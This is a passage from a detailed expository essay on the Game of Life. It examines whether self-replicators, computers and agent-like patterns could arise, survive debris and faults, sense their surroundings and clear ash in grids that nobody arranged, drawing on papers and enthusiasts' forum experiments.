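| random bytes | 29 million |
| random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| the same, with a byte added that helps align the copying | 94,000 |

Random sampling with a well-chosen mix of bytes therefore finds replicators faster than the soup does, and so does slow mutation of programs with the best of these mixes. Knierim and colleagues concluded that interaction is necessary for a replicator to take over, but is not an especially good way of finding one.

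This partly explains the failure of SUBLEQ. One program in 29 million is about as rare as three particular bytes in a row, so BFF replicators can easily arise by chance. If all 25 bytes of the shorter SUBLEQ-style replicator had to be exactly right, the odds would be one in 2^200. Other programs might also replicate, so the true odds could be better. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues doubt that length is the only factor. *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution* (2025) supports that doubt with a simple machine language in which a small rule change makes replicators almost ineffective without affecting the replicator itself.

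The available instructions also affect what replicators go on to do. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, used 524,288 random programs for the Z80, a real processor, and gave programs more chances to interact if they calculated a polynomial correctly. The first successful replicators needed all 32 of their bytes to copy themselves, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. It rose again when replicators appeared that used the Z80's block-copy instruction, which let them copy the whole program with only a few bytes of code and left room for arithmetic. When the experimenters removed that instruction and its close relatives, a longer copying loop evolved instead, but it took over much more slowly.

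All these soups make replication easier than it is in Life. Cotler and colleagues point out that a program in a soup copies only its description, because the interpreter that reads and runs it is part of the world's laws. A machine in Life also has to build the interpreter, which makes it much larger. Greene's smallest replicator fits in a square of about 14 trillion cells, so a random patch of that size would match it with probability 1 in 2^(14 trillion). Much smaller replicators may exist, but universality gives no reason to expect one small enough to appear by chance in any grid that people could simulate.

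On an infinite random grid, even an event this unlikely happens somewhere. But the replicator would need room to work, and Gemini, Greene's patterns and the 0E0P metacell all start on an otherwise empty grid. Their tapes are gliders that cross millions of cells, and one block in the wrong place would destroy part of the description. Their arms are designed for a building site that contains only what they have put there. The metacell treats the absence of a signal from a neighbouring space as 0 and starts building, whether the space is empty or full of ash. LifeWiki's *Andrew J. Wade* mentions a 2021 prototype for clearing ash out of a replicator's way, but none of the machines in the table has such equipment. Cotler and colleagues also leave ash clearing out of their theorem, and they say a fuller theory of self-replication still has to include environmental noise.

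## Would a computer in Life survive in surroundings nobody arranged?

Rendell's and Chapman's computers, like the replicators, start on an otherwise empty grid. On a grid that nobody arranged, they would face both debris and faults. Debris, such as ash and stray gliders, follows the rule of Life and reaches a machine from outside. It moves no faster than one cell per generation, so a barrier might keep it out. A fault is a random change in a cell's state that breaks the rule. A barrier would not protect against faults, because they can strike any cell, including one in the middle of the machine.

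### What a random region becomes

Suppose a designer sets the cells of one large square and a coin toss sets every cell outside it. The outside is turbulent at first and then settles into ash. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas note in *Conway's game "Life" perturbed* (2025) that nine small objects make up 99 per cent of the ash. They are the glider and eight that stay in place: the block, blinker, beehive, boat, ship, tub, loaf and pond. Bigger oscillators are rare. *Growth and Decay in Life-Like Cellular Automata* (2009) cites experiments by Achim Flammenkamp in which the pulsar, which repeats every three generations, turned up once in 20,000 objects. The figure-8, which repeats every eight, turned up once in 33 million.

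In *Winning Ways*, Conway and his co-authors wrote that "intelligent self-reproducing animals" will probably appear eventually in a large enough random grid and spread through parts of it. They did not claim to have proved this. Flammenkamp's counts do not refute the prediction, because it concerns grids far larger than anyone can simulate.

Oscar Cunningham, a Life enthusiast, gave a rough way to work out how large, in a comment on Flint's *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* (2021). A random grid of *A* cells has about *A* places where a given pattern of *n* cells could lie. At each place, every one of the *n* cells has to match, which happens with probability 1/2^*n*. The expected number of copies is therefore

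$$\frac{A}{2^{n}}, \quad \text{which is at least 1 when} \quad n \leq \log_2 A$$

For a square grid 10^60 cells on a side, *A* is 10^120 and log₂ *A* is about 399, almost exactly the number of cells in a 20 by 20 box. A given pattern of that size should appear 0.4 times on average, and each additional cell in the pattern halves that number.

Machines are much bigger than that. The table applies the estimate to some patterns from earlier sections, counting every cell in the rectangle that holds the pattern:

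| Pattern | Cells in its rectangle | Size of random grid needed, in cells |
|---|---|---|
| Gosper gun | 324 | about 10^98 |
| Rendell's first Turing machine, 2000 | 2.7 million | about 10^(819,000) |
| Rendell's universal machine, 2010 | 161 million | about 10^(48 million) |
| Greene's smallest replicator, 2013 | 14 trillion | about 10^(4 trillion) |

Each of these figures is for one exact pattern. Many other patterns could do the same job, some of them smaller, so a computer of some kind might appear on a smaller grid. But on a grid of 10^120 cells, the machines would have to fit into a few hundred cells, and Cunningham doubted that anything so small could do anything clever.

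The estimate also covers only generation 0. A grid of 10^120 cells should start with about 3 × 10^22 Gosper guns in any one orientation, but random cells surround each one. Cunningham expected most guns in such a grid to be destroyed by the chaos they cause. The rest would fire until their streams happened to hit an eater.

Conway seems to have had emptier grids in mind. According to a contributor to *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI*, an older forum discussion, William Poundstone's book *The Recursive Universe* reports that Conway expected living patterns to emerge in huge, very sparse fields, with perhaps one live cell in a billion. At that density, requiring a cell to be dead barely lowers a pattern's probability, so a pattern with *k* live cells appears at a given place with probability of about 10^(−9*k*). Rendell's first Turing machine has 36,500 live cells, so it would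 need a grid of about 10^(328,500) cells. That is still absurdly large, but far smaller than the 10^(819,000) cells that a coin-toss grid would need.

The surroundings would also be less hazardous. A cell can be live in generation 1 only if it has three live neighbours, or is already live and has two, so both cases need three live cells to start close together. There are 56 ways to choose three neighbours out of eight and 28 ways to choose two, so the density after one generation is 84 × (10^−9)³, or about one live cell in 10^25. A machine that arose in such a field would start on a grid almost as empty as the universality theorem assumes. Conway's prediction is easier to believe there, though his animals would still have to cope with debris as they spread.

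### How little it takes to break a circuit

Flint shows a Life computer that adds integers and says that it will stop working if almost any live cell switches off at any time. He gives no measurements, but Vidunas and Vaicekauskas made some for the nine common objects. For each one, they counted the cells near or inside it that would turn it into something else if someone flipped them:

| Object | Live cells | Flips that change it |
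|---|---|---|
| blinker | 3 | 25 |
| tub | 4 | 25 |
| block | 4 | 28 |
| glider | 5 | 32 (average over its phases) |
| boat | 5 | 33 |
| beehive | 6 | 38 |
| ship | 6 | 41 |
| loaf | 7 | 43 |
| pond | 8 | 52 |

Each object has many more dangerous flips than it has live cells, so the greater danger is a nearby dead cell coming alive, which Flint's statement leaves out.

The block is also an exception to what he says. If one of its four cells dies, that cell still has three live neighbours, so it is reborn in the next generation. All 28 dangerous flips are of dead cells in the two rings around the block. For instance, a live cell touching one corner gives the block's nearest cell a fourth neighbour and kills it, while two new cells are born beside it, leaving a boat. Four flips lead to a boat and eight to a beehive. The other 16 leave either nothing or something more complicated.

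Damage from flipping a single cell can spread. Some flips start the same evolution as the R-pentomino, which emits gliders and leaves objects scattered over a wide area. In a circuit, any of these could hit the next component.

Vidunas and Vaicekauskas also looked for "immortal" patterns, which single-cell flips could turn only into other immortal patterns, never into empty space. They used small square grids whose opposite edges join up, so nothing can leave. Starting with a block, they flipped each cell in turn, let the pattern settle, and repeated this with every new pattern they found. They reached more than half a million patterns on the 10 by 10 grid, and none was immortal. But such a small grid has no room for a repair circuit, so a large immortal pattern could still exist.

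### Eaters, borders and walls

The obvious defence against gliders is the eater, but an eater works only against certain objects on certain paths. *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI* points out that a hit from the wrong direction can wreck it. *Unproven conjectures*, a discussion among Life enthusiasts, says that every known glider eater takes at least four generations to return to its original state, and that anything else that touches it in the meantime may break it.

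Builders are still far from a general shield. LifeWiki's list of unsolved questions, *Problem*, includes the Single-Glider-Proof Object Problem, which is to find a finite pattern that can destroy one glider arriving from any direction, on any path, and then continue as if the glider had never arrived. Nobody has found one. A machine in uncontrolled surroundings would have to withstand many gliders, including several at once.

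Cunningham proposed protecting a machine of a billion cells with a border a million cells thick, filled at random with blocks at a density of 0.1 per cent, so that gliders would hit the blocks instead of the machine. A glider would have almost no chance of flying straight through. Even if a block could stop it from only one position at each diagonal step, and that position held a block one time in a thousand, the probability of a clear path would be 0.999^1,000,000, or about 1 in 10^435.

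The border is sacrificial, since a collision may destroy a block, add debris or produce another glider. It would probably hold up well against a short bombardment. Once the outside has settled, most gliders hit ash before they get far, so the ash also gives some shelter. A gun that kept firing along one path would be harder to withstand, because each glider could change what the next one hits. Cunningham thought his border would work but offered no proof.

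A designer can include the border in the starting pattern, but a machine that arose by chance would need its border to arise by chance too. The border covers about 4.1 trillion cells, nearly all of which have to start dead. On a grid where a coin toss sets each cell, about 4,000 times as many cells would have to come up right for the border as the machine itself contains.

Another commenter on Flint's post thought that everything depended on whether Life has a wall that protects one side from anything on the other. A designer could then enclose the machine in thousands of layers of wall, in case one failed. The measurements show that ordinary still lifes are easy to damage, although some have assumed that a row of them would be enough.

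Conway posed a version of this question in 1972. His Immovable Object Problem is to find a finite pattern whose central cell never changes, whatever surrounds the pattern. An impenetrable wall around a single block would solve it, because a cell of the block could serve as the centre. *Problem* still lists the question as open, so nobody knows of such a wall. One contributor to the older forum discussion was fairly sure that no such wall can exist, but added that nobody had proved this.

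A closely related automaton, B2/S2345, does have such walls. In it, a dead cell comes alive with exactly two live neighbours, and a live cell survives with two to five. *Computation with competing patterns in Life-like automaton* (2011) describes a six-by-six still life in this automaton that no disturbance can destroy. A collision between two gliders can set off growth that never stops, but a box made of these still lifes contains it. Rows of them can also guide signals through a logic circuit. So a two-state automaton can have a perfect wall, and the question is whether Life's rule allows one.

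Some stable patterns in Life, by contrast, are fragile. *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?* (2022) describes one called köynnös, made by repeating a block of six by three cells over the whole plane. It never changes if left alone, and no other grid can turn into it. But changing any finite number of its cells, even one, causes damage that spreads at the speed of light and never settles down.

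Even a perfect wall would not protect a universal computer for long, because the computer has to be able to grow and a fixed wall encloses a fixed number of cells. Rendell's growing machine extends its tape in both directions and would soon build into ash. It also throws away used gliders, which cross empty space harmlessly but would hit ash and might send debris back. Chapman's counters need clear space too, since a block that stores a large number has to travel a long way along a diagonal. To run an arbitrary program in uncontrolled surroundings, a machine would therefore have to clear the space it needs.

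A computer in Life might be more likely to survive if it were very large. Flint compares gliders to photons, which can disrupt a device made of a few atoms but have no noticeable effect on a chair. People tend to imagine agents in Life as machines not much larger than a glider's path through them. Perhaps a robust agent would be so large that a single glider affected it as little as a photon affects a person. A contributor to the older discussion imagined creatures with parts 10^100 cells wide.

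This argument works only if Life has a material that absorbs small blows. A chair survives photons because its atoms hold each other in place, and a hit in one spot does not usually set off a reaction throughout the chair. Nothing known in Life behaves like this. An enormous machine built from today's parts would just have more places for a glider to hit. For the comparison to hold, someone would have to find components that stop damage from spreading or repair it faster than it arrives.

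### Faults that break the rule

With faults, the rate matters most. Take the OTCA metapixel. One tick, meaning one simulated generation, takes 35,328 real generations in a square of 2,048 by 2,048 cells, which makes

$$2048^2 \times 35{,}328 \approx 1.5 \times 10^{11}$$

cell updates. If each update goes wrong with probability 7 × 10^−12, a metapixel suffers one fault per tick on average. Ghassaei's array of 225 metapixels would suffer about 1,800 while its simulated oscillator went through its eight generations once.

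Many of these faults would do no harm. A lone live cell in an empty area, for example, dies in the next generation because it has no neighbours. A single block that has to stay in place for a whole tick faces 28 × 35,328, or about 990,000, possible dangerous flips, so at the same fault rate it would last about 150,000 ticks on average. But a metapixel contains many blocks, eaters and streams of spaceships, and a failure in one of them can cause the rest to fail.

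Each level of nested simulation is much more exposed to faults than the one below it. A metapixel made of metapixels needs (1.5 × 10^11)², or about 2 × 10^22, cell updates for each tick, so a fault rate of about 5 × 10^−23 per cell update is enough to cause one fault per tick.

Gunji, Ohzawa and Tanaka (2021), in *Probabilistic Logic Gate in Asynchronous Game of Life with Critical Property*, tried a far higher rate. They let gliders fly undisturbed for 200 generations, then began flipping each cell with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per generation. When a flip hit a glider, the glider stopped travelling in a straight line and broke up, and its remains spread in all directions. This agrees with the counts in the table. With 32 dangerous flips, a glider should last about 310 generations at this rate, long enough to move 78 cells. The gliders in Rendell's first machine have to keep going for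 165,600 generations to double the number on its tape.

### Automata that correct their own errors

Other automata can remember and compute despite faults, and the simplest of them repairs errors with a majority vote. In a rule devised by the mathematician Andrei Toom, each cell looks at itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour, and takes the state that at least two of them share. Suppose that every cell should be dead, but faults have created a square of nine live cells (O is live):

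```
step 0   step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4   step 5
OOO      OO.      O..      ...      ...      ...
OOO      OOO      OO.      O..      ...      ...
OOO      OOO      OOO      OO.      O..      ...
```

The cell in the north-eastern corner dies because its northern and eastern neighbours are both dead and outvote it. This exposes the two cells behind it, and the square wears away one diagonal at a time. An island of any shape shrinks in the same way. Its edges never move outwards to the west or south, since a dead cell there has at most one live cell among its northern and eastern neighbours, and its north-eastern side retreats by one diagonal at every step. If the vote instead included the cell and its neighbours to the north, south, east and west, the square would stay as it is, because each corner cell has two live neighbours and so three live votes out of five.

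Toom proved that if faults are rare enough, an infinite grid running his rule stays mostly dead forever if every cell starts dead, and mostly live if every cell starts live, so the grid can store one bit. To use this for computation, designers can add a third dimension and replace each cell of a one-dimensional automaton with a plane of identical copies. At each step, Toom's rule first corrects errors within each plane, and then each copy updates using the states of its counterparts in the neighbouring planes. According to Péter Gács's paper *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, this gives a fairly simple three-dimensional automaton that can reliably simulate any one-dimensional one, although nobody could build it to arbitrary size in physical space.

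A single row of cells is much harder to protect from noise. In a row, a run of errors has only two ends, however long it is, and many researchers believed that even slight noise would make any such automaton lose all information about its initial state. Gács disproved this in 2001 with an automaton that corrects its own errors on many levels.

Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami (2024), in *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton*, describe a simpler version by Lawrence Gray. It divides the row into groups called colonies, and each cell stores its address within its colony. Suppose each colony has ten cells and a fault changes a cell's address from 8 to 6. The cell's five neighbours on the right have addresses 9, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the cell uses each one to calculate what its own address should be. The third neighbour has address 1 and is three places away, so it gives 1 − 3, which is 8 when the count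 wraps round at ten. The other four also give 8, so the cell changes its address back to 8. The cell uses the majority result, so it would still correct itself if two of the five neighbours were wrong.

Voting among neighbours fails if a fault wipes out most of a colony. Gács solves this by having each colony also act as one cell of a larger automaton, with that cell's state spread over the colony's members. The large cells follow the same rule and form colonies of their own, and so on upwards. A ruined colony is one faulty cell at the next level, which can correct it by the same method and pass the correct information back down.

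A simplified calculation shows why this works only when faults are rare. Suppose that a colony fails only if two faults occur close together, and that there are 10^8 pairs of places and times at which this could happen. If each cell fails with probability ε, the colony fails with probability of about 10^8 × ε². The same formula then gives the failure rate on each higher level:

| Level | Starting from ε = 10^−10 | Starting from ε = 10^−7 |
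|---|---|---|
| cells | 10^−10 | 10^−7 |
| colonies | 10^−12 | 10^−6 |
| colonies of colonies | 10^−16 | 10^−4 |
| next level | 10^−24 | 1 |

When the error rate is below a threshold, here 10^−8, each level is more reliable than the one beneath it. Above the threshold, errors build up faster than the levels can remove them.

Gács's theorem has conditions of this kind. Faults must occur independently, with a probability below some small positive limit. The limit does not shrink as the computation gets longer, so a larger machine does not need more reliable parts. The theorem also requires an infinite row, because in any finite automaton enough faults will eventually coincide to erase everything. It covers only noise below the limit, although Masumori and colleagues write that the automaton is stable against any amount of noise.

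Their own simulation also shows a limit. They ran only the lowest level of Gray's version, with 271 cells in a colony, and replaced the contents of randomly chosen cells for 500 steps. When the noise stopped, the automaton returned to its original state even if the contents of half the cells had been replaced at each step. It failed at 60 per cent. In some of these runs the addresses came back in perfect order but shifted along the row, so they were consistent with each other but wrong.

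*A reliable Turing machine* (2021) uses the same hierarchy to protect a Turing machine. The program that runs the simulation is fixed in the machine's rule so that faults cannot corrupt it, a technique called forced self-simulation. The machine can still run any other program on its tape, and long computations move up to higher and more reliable levels.

### Could Life borrow these methods?

Life is globally universal, so it can simulate Gács's automaton block by block, but this does not show that Life can compute reliably despite faults. Gács's automaton can only correct a cell that is in a wrong state. A fault in Life would damage the block that represents the cell, and a damaged block may no longer represent any state. It could stop sending signals, send the wrong ones, or scatter gliders into neighbouring blocks.

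A simulation of Gács's automaton in Life would share its tolerance of faults only if every damaged block returned to some valid state within a limited time, without harming many of the blocks around it. That state could be wrong, because the simulated automaton could correct it. No known metapixel can recover in this way. An OTCA metapixel keeps its clock, rule table and signal paths in ordinary Life cells, which faults can damage, whereas the self-repair program in Gács's automaton is part of the rule, which no fault can alter. This is also why nested metapixels become less reliable with each level, while Gács's colonies become more reliable.

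Nobody has proved that reliable computation in Life is impossible, and Life avoids one known obstacle because it is irreversible. *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (2021) shows that an automaton needs some irreversibility to compute reliably, since it has to be able to erase errors. Life patterns can erase errors on a small scale, as when a block replaces a missing cell, but nobody has yet built a circuit that can do the same.

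Gunji and colleagues made logic gates that work despite faults, but only by changing the automaton. In their version, each cell has a 13 per cent chance of skipping its update in each generation. They marked out three square areas of a 100 by 100 grid, two for inputs and one for the output. To enter a 1, they filled an input area at random with live cells. They read the output as 1 if more than a tenth of the cells in the output area were live after 1,500 generations. With a fault rate of 1 in 10,000, the arrangement tends to act as an AND gate. At 1 in 1,000, activity spreads more easily and the same arrangement acts as an OR gate. The arrangement makes use of noise, but its designer has to know the fault rate in advance, and the gates give the right answer only with some probability.

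Replicators in other automata are fragile, like those in Life. Masumori and colleagues describe von Neumann's automaton as very unstable under noise. Barry McMullin, who studies artificial life, has argued that this fragility undermines von Neumann's larger aim of explaining how machines could evolve to be more complex, because replicators that break on contact cannot compete for long.

Hiroki Sayama dealt with collisions by changing the rule. In the late 1990s he took Langton's self-copying loop and added a state that dissolves a loop when something goes wrong, such as a collision or a lack of room, which frees the space for other loops. In his next version, the evoloop, a collision can also leave a working loop with altered instructions. Shorter loops copy themselves faster, so they tend to take over. Life's rule is fixed, so a replicator there would have to clear away debris with its own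 circuits.

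## Could a pattern in Life sense and change what lies around it?

A computer in Life that survived in uncontrolled surroundings would still need ways to sense and change them, which universality doesn't provide. Rendell notes that a Turing machine communicates with the outside world only through its tape, and that its speed doesn't matter. But speed becomes important once the input comes from a grid that keeps changing while the machine works.

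### Input during a run

The simulated thermostat reads its temperature from the tape. To read from the real grid, it would need a place where an event outside the machine changes a symbol inside it in a way the program can use. Conway's NOT gate suggests how to build one. Suppose a stream of gliders inside the machine crosses a lane that is open to the outside. A glider that enters along this lane at the right moment destroys one glider in the stream, and the circuits behind the crossing respond to the gap by writing 1 on the tape instead of 0.

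This works only for a glider in the right lane at the right moment. A glider that arrives a few generations early or late may leave debris inside the machine. Parts made of still lifes, like those in Chapman's second counter machine, work with less exact timing because they do nothing until a glider sets them off. But the glider must still be in a particular lane, and the parts need time to recover before the next one arrives. A 1 on the tape carries information about the surroundings only if gliders arrive in that lane more often in some circumstances than in others.

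Peter Wegner claimed in the 1990s that interactive systems, which receive input while they run, are more powerful than Turing machines. His critics replied that each response is a computable function of the inputs so far, so a Turing machine with those inputs on its tape could compute it. If the critics are right, a universal computer in Life can calculate any response an interactive agent might need. But it still has to get the inputs, and nobody can write them on the tape in advance if they depend on what the agent does or on cells whose states nobody knows.

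### Sensing by collision

A block on an empty grid has no effect on anything at a distance, because every cell outside the block stays dead. Life has no equivalent of daylight, which bounces off objects and reaches an eye without the eye having to do anything. To detect a block, a machine has to send something that touches it.

The obvious probe is a glider. Here one approaches a block from the upper left (O is live, and the window stays put):

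```
gen 0    gen 2    gen 3    gen 4    gen 5    gen 6
.O....   ......   ......   ......   ......   ......
..O...   ..O...   .O....   ..O...   ......   ......
OOO...   O.O...   ..OO..   ...O..   ..O...   ......
......   .OO...   .OOO..   .O....   ......   ......
....OO   ....OO   ...OOO   .....O   ....O.   ......
....OO   ....OO   ....OO   ...O.O   ....O.   ......
```

Through generation 2, the glider and the block develop as they would alone. In generation 3, two cells come alive between them because each has live neighbours in both objects. The resulting clump is overcrowded, and most of it dies, leaving six scattered cells in generation 4. Three cells remain in generation 5, and the window is empty by generation 6.

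The sender gets nothing back, but the same would be true if there were no block and the glider kept going, or if the glider hit an eater. A detector on the far side could show whether the glider had hit something, because otherwise the glider would arrive. But somebody would have to put the detector there first, with a clear path to it. And by the time the detector's signal reached the machine, it would be out of date, because the block would be gone.

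According to *Life inside the game of life*, a forum discussion started by an enthusiast called itaibn, a collision between one glider and one block never sends out any gliders, whichever lane the glider arrives on, and most such collisions either move the block or destroy it. The block is one of the most common objects in ash, so a machine that fired gliders and waited for gliders to come back would miss much of what was there.

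Collisions with larger clumps of ash sometimes send a glider back along the same path. Itaibn called this pinging and suggested using it to measure distance. At its speed of *c*/4, a glider takes about 8*d* generations to reach an object *d* cells away and return, plus the length of the collision. A glider that came back after 8,000 generations would have hit something about 1,000 cells away. If many gliders go out and none comes back, the stream has probably run into an eater or something else that absorbs it. Itaibn also saw near misses, in which the returning glider was slightly out of line and left debris on a stretch of path that had been clear.

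A contributor to the same discussion proposed a test that returns a signal when the space is empty. The machine first clears a narrow path and pushes a block out along it to serve as the elbow of a construction arm. It then sets off a reaction at the far end that, if nothing is in the way, makes a small spark and sends a glider back. The machine repeats this next to every location that it needs to be clear. If a glider doesn't return on time, something is there, and the machine clears the path again, pushes out a new elbow and restarts the tests from the beginning.

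The contributor pointed out two weaknesses. Some arrangements of ash would send out a glider that looked like the expected one, so the machine would start building on an obstructed site. A spark that meets ash also changes the ash, possibly with an explosion that leaves more of it than before.

A pattern can sense another without damaging it. In December 2023, a forum member called Goldtiger997 found small groups of objects that release a glider when a lobster, a kind of spaceship, flies past them, and the lobster continues unharmed. Enthusiasts call this kind of detector a heisenburp. In *Construction Challenges and Ideas*, another member asked for a complete device based on these reactions, and in 2026 a member called I6_I6 posted one with a recovery time of 3,123 generations. The device has to be next to the lobster's path beforehand, so it can't search for objects, and a stationary object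 such as a block will never pass it.

### How much warning could a machine get?

A machine might at least detect an approaching glider early enough to prepare for it. Suppose the glider passes a sensor 1,000 cells above and 1,000 cells to the left of the machine. It then takes 4,000 generations to reach the machine.

A warning sent through empty space can't reach the machine before the glider does. Some spaceships travel at *c*/2, compared with the glider's *c*/4, but they move only horizontally or vertically. Such a ship would take 2,000 generations to go 1,000 cells right and another 2,000 to go 1,000 cells down, for the same total of 4,000 as the glider. Cunningham explained in the comments on Flint's post that no influence can spread into empty space faster than half a cell per generation, counting horizontal and vertical steps separately. The machine is 2,000 such steps away, so a signal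 needs at least 4,000 generations to reach it, and any delay at the sensor makes the warning late.

Signals can travel faster through a prepared medium. A 2*c*/3 wire, a diagonal track of stable cells, carries a signal at two-thirds of the speed of light. Along such a wire, the warning would cover the 1,000 cells in 1,500 generations and arrive 2,500 generations before the glider.

At the end of the wire, a receiver must convert the signal into a form the machine's circuits can use. *Miscellaneous topics in Conway's Game of Life* (2005) describes one that Dave Greene built. The signal makes a small group of objects collapse into an R-pentomino, which the surrounding still lifes guide into the circuit. The circuit then produces five gliders. One removes a leftover block, and the other four collide to rebuild the original group. The receiver needs 2,175 generations to recover, so the machine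 might get no warning of a second glider close behind the first.

The wire's advantage grows with its length, at 2.5 generations per cell. The table compares it with the 11,040 generations that Rendell's first Turing machine needs for one cycle, leaving out delays at both ends of the wire:

| Diagonal distance in cells | Glider arrives after | Warning arrives after | Time left | Machine cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
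| 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 0.2 |
| 4,416 | 17,664 | 6,624 | 11,040 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 400,000 | 150,000 | 250,000 | 23 |

With a wire of 1,000 cells, the glider would hit before the machine had read a single symbol. A program that needed 100 cycles on Rendell's machine with a growing tape, as in the thermostat example, would need a wire about 920,000 cells long. A faster wire would not help much, because even a signal moving at the speed of light would take 1,000 generations to cover 1,000 diagonal cells, leaving at most 3,000 before the glider hit. One commenter on Flint's post suggested using fuses, which are trails of cells that burn from one end to the other and might do so at close to this speed. But each fuse would carry only one warning, and there would be time to rebuild it only if the surroundings were extremely sparse.

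A long wire is also easy to hit, because any glider that crosses its line at right angles runs into it. The machine might never detect the break, since a broken wire and an idle one both deliver nothing. Each wire also monitors only one place. Gliders can come from four directions, and those heading in any one direction can strike a square 100,000 cells wide, about the size of Rendell's growing machine, along roughly 200,000 different diagonals.

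A dedicated circuit could react faster than a Turing machine. For example, it could fire a glider at the intruder in much less than a machine cycle. But the builder would have to choose the response in advance, so the agent's program would play no part in it.

Another commenter concluded that an agent in Life could never sense a glider and react in time to build something in front of it. Flint replied that signals in a brain are also much slower than light. People can't put up a barrier in front of each approaching photon. They measure large numbers of photons, build up knowledge of their surroundings and act on that knowledge later.

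This answers part of the objection, since an agent may not need to predict each glider. It could count how many arrive from each direction over a million generations and move its more delicate parts to the side where fewer arrive. But a retina keeps working after it absorbs photons, whereas no known object in Life can absorb gliders from every direction, so the gliders an agent failed to absorb would damage its counting equipment.

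### Firing gliders into ash

Gliders can do almost anything to a target if the builder knows exactly what the target is, and construction arms rely on this. *Miscellaneous topics in Conway's Game of Life* describes a prototype constructor, built by Paul Chapman in 2004, that reads a recipe from a fixed tape and turns it into a slow salvo, a series of gliders in which each arrives after the previous collision has settled. The target is a block or another small object, and whoever writes the recipe knows what state it will be in when each glider arrives.

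A machine can clear simple debris with only partial knowledge of what is there. Callahan (1994) gave a procedure for clearing a band of grid containing only scattered blocks. The machine starts from the edge, where the space is known to be empty, and sends groups of three gliders along the nearest diagonal. If no diagonal touches more than *k* blocks, *k* groups are enough to clear it. The empty region is then one diagonal wider, and the machine moves on to the next. A band of 1,000 diagonals with at most five blocks on each would take 5,000 groups, or 15,000 gliders. The machine doesn't need to locate the blocks, because it fires enough gliders for the worst case. Callahan admitted that an explicit construction would take more work.

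Real ash contains many kinds of object, and the results have been worse. Itaibn disturbed a large pattern of glider guns in Golly, and the resulting chaos destroyed most of them. One gun survived with debris in its path, and its gliders eventually broke through to open space. Another contributor warned that a steady stream of gliders doesn't always break through. It can instead produce a crystal, a regular growth that adds material with each new glider and extends back towards the gun.

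To test the idea, itaibn wrote a script that filled a long diagonal strip with random cells, let it settle for 20,000 generations and then fired gliders into it from one spot at regular intervals. Gliders fired every 200 or every 1,000 generations cleared a path, which was 10,000 cells long in some runs. Intervals of 30 and 100 did not seem to work, and neither did odd intervals. Crystals formed often, but at the longer intervals something usually broke them up. Itaibn used no statistical tests and warned that a path could grow or shrink by hundreds of cells by chance.

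With one glider sent every 200 generations, extending the path by one cell took about 20 gliders, or 4,000 generations. At that rate, a path of 10,000 cells would take 200,000 gliders and 40 million generations. The stream also eventually creates or hits something that absorbs it. Itaibn first estimated that this would happen after about 2.6 million cells, but later called the figure a vast overestimate. The absorbing object is often a beacon, a small oscillator that in some positions can absorb a regular stream of gliders indefinitely. A less regular stream should be able to destroy it.

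These paths are only wide enough for one glider, and widening them has proved much harder. Itaibn tried sending 1,000 gliders along one lane, then 1,000 along the lane beside it, and so on. This seemed to work at first, but in January 2015 itaibn reported that it had failed in further experiments. In 2021 Cunningham fired gliders slowly along twenty adjacent lanes, hoping that the collisions would on average destroy more ash than they created. They created more instead, and a stalagmite of ash grew back towards the source. Another commenter on Flint's post had got the same result with glider guns.

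A machine could send gliders through a narrow path, and itaibn suggested building a computer out of such paths, with simple logic gates where they cross, so that the largest clearing needed would be the size of one gate. But even one gate needs a wider clearing than any of these experiments produced.

Clearing ash can also cause new dangers. Cunningham pointed out that if a machine removes an eater that has been absorbing a gun's gliders, the stream then comes towards the machine. This is one reason to distrust plans that begin by identifying objects and taking them apart. When a commenter proposed using sensors made of spaceships for such a plan, Cunningham replied that a sensor of this kind would create more chaos whenever it hit something unexpected.

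The commenter who had repeated the stalagmite result expected that no fully general "cleaning ray" exists. A ray might still work if it had enough information about the ash in front of it, and she wondered whether a given amount of ash requires a minimum amount of information, as in thermodynamics. Another reader of Flint's post thought that Life's irreversibility made a clearing machine plausible. A machine in a reversible world can only move disorder elsewhere, but in Life disorder can disappear, as it does when the glider and the block annihilate each other. This removes one possible proof that clearing is impossible, but it doesn't provide a method.

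Sensing and changing the surroundings would be easier if they were sparse. *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI* suggests that on a very thinly populated grid, a clever agent could send out salvos in all directions to stop incoming objects, locate debris and gradually remove it. If half of the surrounding cells started live, the agent would need a large safe space around it from the beginning and would still progress very slowly.

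A clearing method also doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a replicator tries to copy itself once, leaving two machines if it succeeds and none if it fails. With a success rate of *p*, it leaves 2*p* machines on average, so the population grows on average when *p* is above one half. The contributor who proposed the spark test made this point, but suspected that in ordinary ash, repeated explosions would keep the replicator from making progress.

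In a later comment on Flint's post, Greene pointed to experiments from October 2021 and wrote that a workable way of cleaning space looked much more likely than it had a year earlier. He described the technique as not entirely proven and said it would not be foolproof, but he thought it might clear large volumes of settled ash reliably enough for a very slow constructor to succeed more than 99 per cent of the time.

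The search was still going on in the summer of 2026. While looking for groups of spaceships that could clear ash, a forum member called PK22 found that a single block can absorb a lightweight and a middleweight spaceship that arrive together. Readers of *Construction Challenges and Ideas* quickly used the reaction to build new oscillators. The reaction is a problem for clearing ash, because the block, one of the most common objects, survives the collision.

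### Does changing the grid require an agent?

Flint had asked for a much bigger change than clearing a building site. In Rohin Shah's summary, the grid is 10^30 cells on a side, and a designer sets the cells in one corner, a square 10^20 cells on a side that makes up one part in 10^20 of the grid. The other cells start at random, and the designer doesn't see them. Flint's control question is whether the designer can set the corner so that, after a very long time, the whole grid looks roughly like a giant smiley face.

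Richard Kennaway, a commenter, gave a short proof that no design can succeed on every grid. The rest of the grid could be empty except for a copy of the designer's square in the opposite corner, rotated by half a turn. The starting grid then looks the same after half a turn, and because the rule is the same in every direction, so does every later generation. The grid can therefore never become a smiley face, which looks different upside down. So Flint asked instead for success on at least 99 per cent of possible surroundings.

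One possible approach is to build an agent in the corner that gathers information with sensors, forms hypotheses about the grid and acts on them. Flint noted that it would have to do this while growing or copying itself and withstanding gliders. He then proposed the stronger hypothesis that any pattern that gains control of a region much larger than itself must work by perception, cognition and action.

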